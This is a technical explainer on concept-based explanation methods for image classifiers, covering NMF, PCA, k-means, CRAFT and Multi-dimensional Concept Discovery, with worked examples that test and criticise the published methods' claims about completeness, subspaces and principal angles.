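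The NMF dictionary is generally not unique either. If the training vectors are (3, 1) and (2, 1), the parts (1, 0) and (1, 1) rebuild both exactly, but so do (1, 0) and (0, 1). The contributions to the logit of (3, 1) are 4 and 3 with the first pair, and 6 and 1 with the second. Both pairs satisfy every constraint of NMF and give complete attributions, so in practice the result often depends on the software's starting point. A standard algorithm alternates between the two matrices, fixing one and finding the best values for the other, until the error stops falling. It ends at a local minimum, which may be different for a different starting point.

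### The 2021 comparison

In a 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues compared PCA, NMF and k-means. Their computational experiments used two ResNet-50 classifiers, one for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and one for CUB, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. They fitted a separate dictionary of 5 to 50 concepts for each class and passed the rebuilt feature vectors to the original head. They measured how often the predicted label stayed the same, with the top five classes as candidates, and how far the logit of the true class moved relative to its size. The second measure is the completeness gap ū·w in relative form.

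PCA came closest to the original predictions on both measures. NMF was almost as close with few concepts but fell further behind as their number grew, and k-means was the worst. PCA's lead is unsurprising because, by the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem, no other set of k directions has a smaller squared reconstruction error on the training vectors. With 30 or more concepts, a classifier using the reconstructed vectors instead of the originals lost 2 to 5% in accuracy under PCA or NMF. Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting this loss and deploying the approximate classifier where exact explanations matter, since the contributions add up exactly to its own logits.

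The user study randomly assigned 157 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to nine groups, one for each combination of three methods and three classifiers. Each test image had one concept highlighted, and participants picked the matching concept from five candidates from the same class, each shown with five example images. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. Participants did this for 15 images after five practice ones.

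| Classifier | NMF | k-means | PCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA with all three classifiers (p < 0.001 for each), but its lead over k-means was significant only with Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). Participants also described each concept in one or two words. Only for the bird images did their descriptions agree significantly more under NMF and k-means than under PCA. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the PCA group got 37.8% right but reported 78.3% confidence, close to the NMF group's 77.7%. As in the study by Achtibat and colleagues, confidence was a poor guide to whether people had understood the explanation.

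The groups had only about 17 people each, but PCA's deficit is too large and too consistent to be explained by the small group size. Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which probably helped the method with the lowest scores. Part of the deficit may come from the display, which showed example images only from the high end of each axis, although images can lie far out at either end of a PCA axis. The study also didn't test ACE itself, since the k-means groups saw clusters of feature vectors rather than image segments.

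Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF gives the better explanations overall. The choice is between PCA's smaller gap and concepts that people can recognise.

### CRAFT and the dictionary-learning view

*CRAFT* also uses NMF, but on random crops of images, averaging the activations over each crop into a single feature vector. If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and runs NMF on their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. The paper criticises ICE for treating grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This criticism seems inconsistent with how ICE stacks its feature vectors, since the rows of V don't record where in the image they came from.

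CRAFT ranks concepts by Sobol indices instead of contributions. It multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the variance in the output is due to each concept, including its interactions with others. With a linear head, a concept's index for a single input is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all squared contributions. Contributions of 4 and 3 give indices of 16/25 = 0.64 and 9/25 = 0.36. A contribution of −3 would also give 0.36, so the index can't be used to tell whether a concept raised or lowered the logit.

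Participants in the paper's user study saw images with explanations, then predicted the classifier's output on new images. Their score is their accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations. For a classifier of huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, compared with 1.34 for the best heatmap method and 1.15 for ACE. For fossil leaves, the differences were small (1.15, 1.13 and 1.05 respectively). For two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, and no method did better than no explanation. Recognisable concepts evidently don't always help people predict a classifier's output.

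Fel and colleagues showed that k-means, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders all solve the same problem, called dictionary learning. Each approximates the matrix of activations as closely as possible by a product of coefficients and directions, and the methods differ only in the constraints they place on those coefficients and directions.

| Method | Coefficients | Directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k-means | one is 1, the rest are 0 | any |
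| PCA | any | orthogonal, of length one |
| NMF | zero or positive | zero or positive |
| Sparse autoencoder | output of an encoder, at most K non-zero | any |

They also compared the first three methods on ten ImageNet classes. For ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. They then refitted each method on different subsets of the images and measured how much the directions changed. The scores, where lower means more stable, were 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. NMF was much more stable than PCA, even though its solution isn't unique in theory. One possible reason is that PCA axes with nearly equal variance can mix when the data change slightly.

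Fel and colleagues also proved that, with a linear head, s_i(p_i·w) gives the best ranking of concepts for a deletion test, which removes concepts in order of importance and measures how quickly the logit falls. Each removal lowers the logit by exactly that concept's contribution, so removing the largest first makes it fall fastest. But the proof assumes a given dictionary, so it doesn't help choose one. All four methods in the table give each concept a single direction, so if a network uses several directions for one property, they have to split it into several concepts.

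## Concepts as subspaces: Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery

In Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), Vielhaben and colleagues define a concept as a linear subspace of feature space, spanned by any number of basis vectors rather than limited to one direction. Concepts in the same model can differ in dimension and meet at any angle. MCD finds them by grouping feature vectors that lie near a common subspace and taking the main PCA axes of each group, but the algebra in this section works for subspaces however they are found.

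### From neurons to subspaces

Suppose the last hidden layer has four channels, with φ = (3, 2, 1, 1) and w = (2, 1, 1, −1), so the score w·φ is 8. Let eᵢ be the axis of the i-th channel, so that e₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0). The table shows how this score is divided under each of the four kinds of concept that Vielhaben and colleagues distinguish.

| Kind of concept | Example | Contributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
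| Neurons | e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄ | 6, 2, 1, −1 |
| Orthogonal directions | e₁ + e₂, e₁ − e₂, e₃, e₄ | 7.5, 0.5, 1, −1 |
| Directions at any angle | e₁, e₂, e₁ + e₃, e₄ | 4, 2, 3, −1 |
| Subspaces at any angle | span(e₁, e₂), span(e₁ + e₃), span(e₄) | 6, 3, −1 |

The orthogonal directions come from rotating the first two axes by 45°, as PCA might. The directions in the next row are not all orthogonal, since e₁ + e₃ is at 45° to e₁. The last row combines e₁ and e₂ into one two-dimensional concept, the plane they span. Each kind of concept is a special case of the next, because the neuron axes are one set of orthogonal directions, directions in general need not be orthogonal, and a direction is a one-dimensional subspace.

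Merging e₁ and e₂ adds their contributions of 4 and 2 into a total that does not depend on which vectors are chosen to span the plane. The separate contributions do depend on that arbitrary choice. If e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂, which span the same plane, replace e₁ and e₂ in the third row, the contributions become 6 and 0, but the total is still 6.

ICE, the method from the previous section, fits this scheme when it uses PCA, apart from the constant term that centring adds. With NMF it doesn't quite fit, because NMF's directions can be at any angle but its coefficients can't be negative. This is why the parts (1, 0) and (1, 1) missed the logit of φ = (1, 2) by 0.5. MCD's algebra allows the coefficient −1, so the contributions become −2 and 6, which add up to the logit of 4. To get this exact sum, MCD has to allow a concept to be present in a negative amount. A subspace has no positive side, because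 it contains −v whenever it contains v.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary doesn't fit either, because it usually has more directions than the feature space has dimensions. Many combinations of these directions therefore produce the same φ, and the encoder determines which one is used.

### Does a concept need several dimensions?

*Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2022), the forerunner of MCD, argued that a single vector can't capture a concept's diversity, because concepts are abstract and their instances differ from one another. The four button channels in VGG-16 from the first section are an example. The 2023 MCD paper adds that if a property takes up several directions, a method limited to single directions has to list it as several concepts, which makes the explanation longer but no more informative.

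Vielhaben and colleagues also argue for linear subspaces from the network's architecture. Only linear operations follow the last hidden layer, so linear subspaces are the most general structures that the rest of the network can separate. This argument supports using linear concepts, but doesn't show that they should be multi-dimensional. The logit of a class depends on φ only through its component along a single direction, w. Within the plane span(e₁, e₂), moving along (2, 1, 0, 0) changes the logit, while moving along the perpendicular direction (1, −2, 0, 0) has no effect. For one class, a single number per concept would therefore be enough, however many dimensions the concept has.

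The other dimensions matter because each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes has its own w, and a direction that doesn't affect one class's score may be important to another's. They also help describe what the concept looks like across images. Whether a concept needs them depends on how feature vectors vary in a particular network, so it can't be inferred from the linearity of the head.

### Splitting the feature vector

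MCD adds a remainder subspace to the concepts it has found. This subspace is the orthogonal complement of the concepts' combined span. MCD then splits φ in three steps.

1. Write the basis vectors of all concepts and of the remainder as the columns of a matrix M.
2. Compute M⁻¹φ. This gives one coefficient for each basis vector.
3. For each concept l, multiply its basis vectors by their coefficients and add up the results. The sum is φˡ, the part of φ that belongs to concept l.

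With n concepts, the result is

φ = φ¹ + φ² + … + φⁿ + φ^⊥,

where the superscripts are labels rather than powers and φ^⊥ is the part in the remainder.

For example, the concepts span(e₁, e₂) and span(e₁ + e₃) leave span(e₄) as the remainder. The third entry of φ = (3, 2, 1, 1) can only come from the second concept, so φ² = (1, 0, 1, 0). The fourth entry can only come from the remainder, so φ^⊥ = (0, 0, 0, 1). This leaves φ¹ = (2, 2, 0, 0). The split projects φ obliquely onto the plane span(e₁, e₂), moving parallel to the other concept and the remainder. An orthogonal projection would instead give (3, 2, 0, 0), the point in the plane nearest to φ.

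The second step needs M to be invertible. To ensure this, Vielhaben and colleagues assume that the concepts are pairwise disjoint, meaning that any two share only the origin. This assumption is too weak, because disjoint subspaces are not always independent. Subspaces are independent if their dimensions add up to the dimension of their joint span. *Scalable Sparse Subspace Clustering by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (You, Robinson and Vidal, 2015), one of the clustering papers that MCD draws on, gives the example of three lines in a plane. If the lines are different and pass through the origin, they are disjoint, but their dimensions add up to three while their joint span has only two.

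For example, let φ = (3, 2) and w = (2, 1), and let the concepts be the lines through (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). For any number t,

φ = (3 − t)·(1, 0) + (2 − t)·(0, 1) + t·(1, 1).

The contributions are 6 − 2t, 2 − t and 3t. With t = 0 they are 6, 2 and 0, and with t = 2 they are 2, 0 and 6. They always add up to 8, so checking the sum would never reveal the problem. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest turning the intersection of two concepts into a separate concept, but that doesn't help here because no two of the lines meet outside the origin.

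The right condition is independence, which for two subspaces is the same as disjointness. With more subspaces, the difference can matter in practice. *Exact Subspace Segmentation and Outlier Detection by Low-Rank Representation* (2011) gives an example of 11 pairwise disjoint subspaces of dimension 20 in a 200-dimensional space, which can't be independent because their dimensions add up to 220. MCD's main experiments used about five concepts per class, with an average of 44 dimensions per concept, in a 2,048-dimensional space, so the subspaces were probably independent. Computing the rank of the stacked basis vectors would show whether they were.

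Concepts that are independent but nearly parallel can make attributions very large and sensitive to noise. Let φ = (3, 2) and w = (2, 1) again, with one concept along (1, 0) and the other along (1, 0.1), which are less than 6° apart. The only possible split of φ is −17·(1, 0) + 20·(1, 0.1), and the contributions are −34 and 42. If the second entry of φ rises from 2 to 2.1, they become −36 and 44.1. These attributions are unique and complete, but they would be a poor explanation of a score of 8.

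### Relevances, heatmaps and activation maps

The relevance of concept l is rˡ = φˡ·w. Taking the dot product of both sides of the split with w gives

r¹ + r² + … + rⁿ + r^⊥ = φ·w = logit − b.

This is the completeness relation of MCD, with the zero vector as the baseline. In the four-channel example, the relevances are (2, 2, 0, 0)·w = 6, (1, 0, 1, 0)·w = 3 and (0, 0, 0, 1)·w = −1, which add up to 8. Orthogonal projection onto each concept separately would give (3, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 2, 0), with contributions of 8 and 6. With the remainder's −1, the contributions would add up to 13, which is 5 too high because both projections include part of the first channel.

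Vielhaben and colleagues note that the relevances also satisfy the Shapley axioms, because the score is a plain sum of the parts' contributions.

Because the split is linear, MCD can apply it at each location of the image before pooling, and the average of the results equals the split of the average vector. Suppose the image has two locations with feature vectors (4, 4, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 2, 0), whose average is (3, 2, 1, 1). The first vector has no component in the concept span(e₁ + e₃), and the second lies entirely within it. The relevances, divided by two for the average, are as follows.

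| | span(e₁, e₂) | span(e₁ + e₃) | Remainder | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location 1 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| Location 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | −1 | 8 |

The last column is the class activation map from the first section, and the columns before it divide that map among the concepts. Each concept's column, enlarged to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, is a concept relevance heatmap. Because the interpolation is linear, the heatmaps still add up to the enlarged class activation map at every pixel. The first channel is active at both locations, but MCD assigns it to a different concept at each, which a table of single channels can't do.

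A relevance heatmap combines how strongly a concept is present with how much the class depends on it. MCD therefore also computes a concept activation map, which shows the length |φˡ| at each location and doesn't involve w. To make the values comparable within an image, it divides them by the length of the image's longest feature vector. In the example, that vector is (4, 4, 0, 2), with length 6, so the plane span(e₁, e₂) has an activation of 5.66/6 = 0.94 at location 1, and the line span(e₁ + e₃) has 2.83/6 = 0.47 at location 2. For a different class with weights (1, −1, 0, 0), the plane would have the same activation at location 1 but a relevance of zero.

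MCD illustrates each concept with prototypes, the test images that activate it most strongly. Activation maps also work at earlier layers and for models without a classification head. Relevances need a linear head, and relevance heatmaps also need average pooling before it. ResNets and Swin transformers meet both requirements, but vision transformers that predict from a single special token do not.

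Because the split is oblique, one concept's part of a vector can be longer than the vector itself. For the nearly parallel concepts above, the part 20·(1, 0.1) has a length of about 20, while φ has a length of only 3.6. A bright region in an activation map may therefore mean that two similar concepts almost cancel there, not that either one is strongly present.

The 2022 method of Vielhaben and colleagues measured a concept's presence by the angle between the feature vector and the concept, which does not depend on the other concepts. In the example, the feature vector at location 2 is at 45° to the plane span(e₁, e₂), so by this measure the plane is partly present there, although MCD gives it an activation of zero. The 2022 method also had no completeness relation for its concepts. It turned each concept into a mask and scored the masked region with integrated gradients or another existing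 attribution method.

### Many concept sets, one total

The completeness relation holds for any independent set of subspaces, because the remainder absorbs whatever the concepts leave out. To measure how much they leave out, Vielhaben and colleagues define the completeness score

η = 1 − |w^⊥|² / |w|²,

where w^⊥ is the orthogonal projection of the class weights onto the remainder. In the example, w^⊥ = (0, 0, 0, −1) and |w|² = 7, so η = 6/7, or about 0.86.

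The score η describes a class rather than an image, and it is not a share of the logit. For φ = (3, 2, 1, 1), the two concepts contribute 9 to a logit of 8, because the remainder contributes −1. If η = 1, the remainder has no effect on the class for any image. If η = 0, every concept is orthogonal to w and has zero relevance, so the remainder accounts for the entire logit. The completeness relation holds in both cases.

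Neither the relation nor η can identify the right concepts, as a comparison of several choices for the same φ and w shows.

| Concepts | Relevances | Remainder | Sum | η |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| span(e₁, e₂) and span(e₁ + e₃) | 6 and 3 | −1 | 8 | 6/7 |
| span(e₁, e₂) and span(e₃) | 8 and 1 | −1 | 8 | 6/7 |
| span(e₂, e₁ − e₃) and span(e₁ + e₃) | 3 and 6 | −1 | 8 | 6/7 |
| span(w) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

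The first three choices divide the same three-dimensional space in different ways, and η depends only on that space. The plane span(e₁, e₂) is a concept in both of the first two rows, but its relevance changes from 6 to 8 because the other concept is different. So a concept's relevance can't be interpreted without knowing the other concepts in the set.

The last row is the most worrying because its only concept, the class's own weight vector, achieves a perfect η with a single dimension but explains nothing, since it attributes the score to whatever produces the score. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that a method could reach a high η by letting one concept grow until it covers most of feature space, and they report the dimension of the concepts for this reason. But a limit on dimension wouldn't exclude span(w). MCD avoids this shortcut because it clusters the feature vectors without using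 w. The weights do influence the number of clusters, which Vielhaben and colleagues choose so that η reaches a set level. A method that searched for the subspaces by maximising η, however, would find span(w).

### Angles between subspaces

Principal angles describe how two subspaces are oriented relative to each other. Two lines have one principal angle, while two larger subspaces have several. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors that are each orthogonal to the first vector chosen from their own subspace, and so on until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. If the columns of matrices A and B are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces (orthogonal vectors of length one), the principal angles are the arccosines of the singular values of AᵀB.

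Each principal angle lies between 0° and 90°. *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) notes that the number of zero angles equals the dimension of the intersection. Two concepts are therefore disjoint exactly when their smallest principal angle is above zero. For example, the plane span(e₁, e₂) and the line span(e₁ + e₃) are disjoint because their only principal angle is 45°.

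The Grassmann distance combines the angles θ₁, …, θ_p into one number, √(θ₁² + … + θ_p²), with the angles in radians. MCD divides this by √p, giving the root mean square of the angles, which makes concepts of different sizes easier to compare. The scaled distance is 0 if all angles are zero and π/2, or about 1.57, if the subspaces are orthogonal. This is its maximum because, as *Maximum volume coordinates for Grassmann interpolation* (2025) states, the unscaled distance is at most √p·π/2. Vielhaben and colleagues incorrectly give the range of the scaled distance as 0 to π.

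A high distance doesn't prove that two concepts are disjoint, either. If two subspaces of dimension 44 share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal, 43 of their principal angles are 90° and one is zero. Their scaled distance is 1.55, almost the maximum, although they intersect in a line. The smallest principal angle would reveal this immediately. Subspaces of unequal dimension need some care too, because a line inside a plane has distance zero from it without being equal to it. (Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, give a geometric account of how to extend the Grassmann distance to such cases.)

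Vielhaben and colleagues use principal angles to support a score for how important a concept is to a class across all images. They split w in the same way as φ, into w¹ + … + wⁿ + w^⊥, and take |wˡ|/|w| as the global relevance of concept l. For orthogonal concepts, the squares of these ratios add up to η, although they write that the ratios themselves do. With span(e₁, e₂) and span(e₃), the ratios are 0.85 and 0.38, which add up to 1.22, and the squares are 5/7 and 1/7, which add up to 6/7.

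When the concepts aren't orthogonal, the global relevance can be zero for an important concept. Let w = (1, 0), with one concept along (1, 0) and the other along (1, 1). The weight vector lies entirely in the first concept, so the second has a global relevance of zero. But φ = (3, 2) splits into (1, 0) and (2, 2), with relevances of 1 and 2, so the second concept supplies two thirds of the score. This happens because rˡ depends on the orthogonal projection of w onto the concept, which can be very different from the oblique part wˡ.

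Vielhaben and colleagues recognise that the lengths |wˡ| are harder to interpret without orthogonality. The squared length |w|² then contains a term |wᵏ||wˡ| cos α for each ordered pair of different concepts, where α is the angle between wᵏ and wˡ. They claim that α lies between the smallest and the largest principal angle of the two concepts, which would give an upper and a lower bound on |w|². The lower bound is wrong, but the upper bound is correct because the angle between a vector from one subspace and a vector from the other can't be smaller than the smallest principal angle.

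The plane span(e₁, e₂) in four dimensions can be tilted by 10° to give a second plane with basis vectors 0.985e₁ + 0.174e₃ and 0.985e₂ + 0.174e₄. Both principal angles between the planes are 10°, but e₁ is perpendicular to 0.985e₂ + 0.174e₄. The sum w of these two vectors has |w|² = 2, which is below the claimed lower bound of 1 + 1 + 2 cos 10° = 3.97.

*lp-Recovery of the Most Significant Subspace among Multiple Subspaces with Outliers* (2010) describes the geometry behind this. The vectors that define the principal angles come in pairs, one from each subspace, and vectors from different pairs are orthogonal however small the principal angles are. The claim fails even for two lines 10° apart, since wᵏ and wˡ can point in nearly opposite directions, which makes α 170°.

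A correct lower bound uses −cos θ_min in place of cos θ_max, where θ_min and θ_max are the smallest and largest principal angles. For the two planes, this gives 2 − 1.97 = 0.03. When concepts are close together, the lengths |wˡ| and the principal angles therefore barely constrain the length of w. Vielhaben and colleagues' conclusion that the lengths remain informative as long as the angles are known now looks too optimistic. This doesn't affect the relevances rˡ for single images.

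### Should concepts be orthogonal?

Orthogonal concepts would avoid most of these difficulties. Each φˡ would be the point in its concept nearest to φ, so it wouldn't depend on the other concepts and could never be longer than φ. The squared activations would add up to |φ|², and the squared global relevances would add up to η.

Vielhaben and colleagues describe a variant of MCD that makes its concepts orthogonal after finding them. It first keeps the concept with the highest η on its own. It then repeatedly adds the concept that raises η the most, after rotating it into the orthogonal complement of those already kept. In the four-channel example, span(e₁, e₂) alone has η = 5/7 and span(e₁ + e₃) has 4.5/7, so the plane comes first and the line rotates to span(e₃). The plane's relevance rises from 6 to 8 and the line's falls from 3 to 1, because the plane now takes all of the first channel,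 including the share that had belonged to the line. In the opposite order, the line would stay as it was and the plane would become span(e₂, e₁ − e₃), with relevances of 3 for the plane and 6 for the line. The division of what two concepts share is therefore still arbitrary, but it now depends on the order in which one processes them.

The main objection to orthogonality, already raised against PCA, is that nothing in training explicitly keeps the directions of related concepts at right angles. Recent theory suggests that this is only partly true. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) studies a layer whose activations are a sum z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m, where a_i is the direction that represents feature i and z_i is the feature's value. Only a few values are non-zero at once. A later layer reads feature i through a probe, a vector b_i whose dot product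 with the activations should be close to z_i.

To read a feature without interference, a probe must be orthogonal to the other features' directions, but the feature directions need not be orthogonal to one another. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are unit vectors separated by an angle θ. If θ isn't zero, there is always a probe b₁ with b₁·a₁ = 1 and b₁·a₂ = 0, but its length is at least 1/sin θ, which is 1.4 at 45° and 5.8 at 10°. When two concepts are single directions, MCD's coefficients are the readings of such probes, which explains why nearly parallel concepts amplified a small change in φ so much.

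Garg and colleagues prove that many features can have representation directions that are all close together. They start from nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, c_m, a* and b*, and give feature i the representation direction a_i = c_i + λa* and the probe b_i = c_i + λb*. All the representation directions share the large component λa*, but the probes barely respond to it, because b* and every c_i are nearly orthogonal to a*. With λ = 3, any two representation directions have a cosine of about 0.9 (an angle of 26°), and the readings can still be as accurate as desired if the layer has enough neurons.

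This arrangement needs long vectors. Garg and colleagues also show that if representation vectors and probes have a length of at most 1, the directions of different features must become orthogonal as the reading error goes to zero. This result depends on keeping the limit at 1. For error-free readings, their bound on the cosine between two features is √(1 − 1/γ⁴), where γ is the greatest length allowed. For γ = 1.1 the bound is 0.56, which allows an angle of 56°, and for γ = 1.5 it allows an angle as small as 26°.

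Training often penalises large weights, which would tend to keep probes short, so there may be some pressure towards orthogonality even if no part of training requires it. The strength of that pressure in a trained network has to be measured, since the theorem doesn't address it. The theorem also assumes that the network must be able to read every feature separately, in any sparse combination with the others. That is plausible for unrelated features in a language model, but less so for the parts of an animal, which usually appear together. The output layers of an image classifier distinguish classes rather than concepts, and may never need a probe that separates a dog's head from its fur.

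## Subspace concepts tested on image classifiers

MCD's algebra works for any independent subspaces, so the method's value depends on how it finds them. Vielhaben and colleagues use sparse subspace clustering, which groups vectors by the subspace they lie in rather than by their distance from one another. They first applied it to concepts in 2022, in MCD's predecessor, SSCCD, and changed the procedure little for MCD.

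### Finding subspaces by sparse self-representation

The user picks a set of images, usually from one class, and runs them through the network. Vielhaben and colleagues then draw a random sample of n feature vectors from all locations in those images and process them in five steps.

1. Write each feature vector as a combination of the other vectors in the sample, with as few non-zero coefficients as possible. No vector may use itself. The coefficients form an n by n matrix R.
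2. Drop the outliers. A vector that shares no subspace with the others needs many coefficients or large ones, so a large sum of absolute coefficients marks an outlier. Vielhaben and colleagues set the threshold at the 75th percentile and compute R again for the vectors that remain.
3. Build the affinity matrix |R| + |Rᵀ|. Its entry for two vectors is large if either one helps to rebuild the other.
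4. Apply spectral clustering, which treats the vectors as nodes of a graph, with the affinities as the strengths of the links, and cuts the graph where the links are weakest. The user can fix the number of clusters or read it off the largest gap in the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix computed from the affinities.
5. Run PCA on each cluster and keep the leading axes as the basis of the concept. A 1971 heuristic by Fukunaga and Olsen sets the dimension by counting the axes whose variance is not negligible next to the largest.

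The first step works because a vector in a d-dimensional subspace can be written as a combination of at most d suitable vectors from that subspace, while a combination of vectors outside it usually takes more. Suppose the five vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 5). The third is the sum of the first two, and each of the first two is the third minus the other. The last two are multiples of each other. All affinities between the first three vectors and the last two are zero, so spectral clustering returns a plane and a line. K-means with two clusters would put (0, 0, 5) in a cluster of its own, because it is far from the other four.

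Real feature vectors are noisy, so Vielhaben and colleagues use an elastic-net version of the first step, which allows an inexact match and penalises both the absolute and the squared size of the coefficients. One parameter, γ, balances sparsity against robustness to noise. They set it to 10 because this made the computation fastest, and found that values from 5 to 50 gave similar results.

Dropping outliers sounds like what Zhang and colleagues criticised ACE for doing, but the consequences are milder here because the split of φ still covers every vector at test time.

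A more serious problem is that the clustering and the split rest on different assumptions. The clustering assigns each feature vector to one subspace, but the split then writes each vector as a sum of parts from all the subspaces. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) credits the 2023 MCD paper as the first to treat a concept as genuinely multi-dimensional, but objects that MCD assigns each location to a single subspace instead of a sum of several. This objection applies to the clustering but not to the split.

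Because of the mismatch, a high dimension may mean either that a concept is varied or that the clustering has merged several things that occur together. Suppose a network represents wheels along (1, 0) and asphalt along (0, 1), and nearly every location that shows one also shows some of the other. The feature vectors might be (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3). Each is a combination of the other two, so the clustering finds one two-dimensional concept, although the network has two one-dimensional ones. Such mixtures are probably common, because each location in the last layer of a ResNet-50 depends on a large part of the image.

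### The 2022 experiments

The SSCCD experiments were mostly visual. Vielhaben and colleagues fixed the number of concepts at five and compared the SSCCD subspaces with PCA directions in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For "basketball", a class with very varied images, four of the subspaces corresponded to shirts, heads, the ball, and the gym's floor or walls, while the fifth was not active in any test image. PCA found no concept for the ball, and its concepts were less localised. PCA did better for "golden retriever", whose images are more alike, although it split the dog's nose across two directions.

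They also tested whether concepts carry over between classes. They extracted four concepts for each of four vehicle classes and four more for the classes combined, labelled all 20 by hand and computed the Grassmann distances between them. The wheel concepts were close to one another, and so were the background concepts. When they applied four of the wheel concepts to images from different classes, the resulting maps were almost indistinguishable.

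For police vans, the most relevant concepts in VGG-16 were the livery, the windows and the tyres. In ResNet-50, emergency lights were the second most relevant concept, while VGG-16 had no concept for them. A heatmap for a single image wouldn't have revealed this difference as easily.

One check in the appendix weakens the case for multi-dimensional concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues reduced each subspace to its first PCA axis and redrew the maps. They concluded that one-dimensional concepts can also be useful, provided they are derived from the method's clusters. Some of the advantage over plain PCA may therefore come from clustering the vectors first, regardless of how many dimensions each concept has.

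### Fewer concepts, but not fewer directions

In their 2023 paper, Vielhaben and colleagues compared the methods quantitatively on ten ImageNet classes that roughly match the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a small benchmark: airliner, beach wagon, hummingbird, Siamese cat, ox, golden retriever, tailed frog, zebra, container ship and police van. They used a ResNet-50 with newer weights from an improved training procedure, which they call ResNet50v2. They worked in its last hidden layer and, for each class and method, increased the number of concepts until η reached 0.5.

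Besides MCD, they tested a version with k-means in place of sparse subspace clustering, the version that makes the subspaces orthogonal afterwards, and ICE with PCA. The fourth column below is the product of the second and third, and is only approximate because those are averages.

| Method | Concepts per class | Dimensions per concept | Directions in total | Scaled Grassmann distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
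| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 | 1.19 |
| MCD, made orthogonal | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 | 1.57 |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 | 0.83 |
| ICE with PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 | 1.57 |

Vielhaben and colleagues emphasise that ICE needs 30 times as many concepts as MCD to reach the same η, and conclude that multi-dimensional concepts give more concise explanations. But when directions are counted instead of concepts, MCD is less concise than PCA. It takes about 212 directions to cover half of the squared length of w, while PCA takes 147. MCD's subspaces group the directions into fewer concepts but don't reduce the number of directions needed.

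Grouping directions into concepts may still be useful, since a person can look through five concepts but not 147. However, MCD's smaller number of concepts is an advantage only if the directions within each concept belong together. η does not measure this, because it depends only on the concepts' joint span. Sorting the 147 PCA axes into five arbitrary groups of about 29 would also give five concepts with an η of 0.5, using fewer directions than MCD, but those concepts would not be a good explanation.

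K-means beats MCD on number of concepts alone, with 2.7 against 4.8, but its concepts are larger and closer together, with a root-mean-square angle of about 48° compared with 68° for MCD. Vielhaben and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few large concepts, which may overlap heavily, and many small ones, which fragment the explanation. Their evidence for preferring the middle of the range is their own visual inspection of example images from three classes. They judged MCD's concepts "medium broad", those of k-means "very broad", and those of both orthogonal methods broad in one case and narrow in the rest.

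A random subspace of 212 dimensions in the 2,048-dimensional feature space would contain about 10% of the squared length of w. All four methods reach 50% with 212 directions or fewer, so each finds directions that matter much more to the class than random ones would.

### Removing concepts from images

The second test, which earlier concept papers call smallest destroying concepts, checks whether the classifier depends most on the concepts with the highest relevance. Vielhaben and colleagues remove concepts from the image itself. Subtracting a concept's part φˡ from the feature vector instead wouldn't test this, because the logit would fall by exactly the relevance rˡ for any concept.

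They assign each region of the image to the concept with the strongest activation there, with the remainder as one of the candidates. They rank the concepts by their relevance within their own regions, paint over the regions one concept at a time, starting with the most relevant, and record accuracy against the number of pixels removed. An inpainting algorithm fills each hole from its surroundings, which keeps the image more realistic than a grey patch would. Counting pixels instead of concepts is sensible because a method with large regions would otherwise look better just for removing more of the image.

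With PCA and with the orthogonal version of MCD, accuracy dropped after the first concept and then stayed nearly flat. Among the other methods, MCD had the steepest decline, ahead of k-means and ACE. In an example image of a golden retriever, both orthogonal methods covered the head and fur with one concept, while MCD separated them. Four of MCD's five concepts for that image had noticeable relevance, compared with only one for each orthogonal method.

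The orthogonal version of MCD spans the same space as MCD, with subspaces of the same size, so its failure can't be due to η or to the number of dimensions. A likely cause is the ReLU, which leaves feature vectors without negative entries. Such vectors can be orthogonal only if they have no active channel in common, so the vectors of one class tend to share a large component. Orthogonal subspaces can't share that component, and the one MCD processes first takes most of it. Vielhaben and colleagues similarly say that orthogonality prevents concepts from reflecting their natural similarity.

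This also limits what the test can show about dimension. PCA's directions are both one-dimensional and orthogonal, and the orthogonal version of MCD shows that orthogonality alone is enough to cause the stall. NMF, which Zhang and colleagues had already recommended over PCA, would have been the natural comparison. Without it, the only method tested that uses single directions without requiring them to be orthogonal is ACE, which differs from MCD in many other ways, including its segments and its ranking by TCAV scores.

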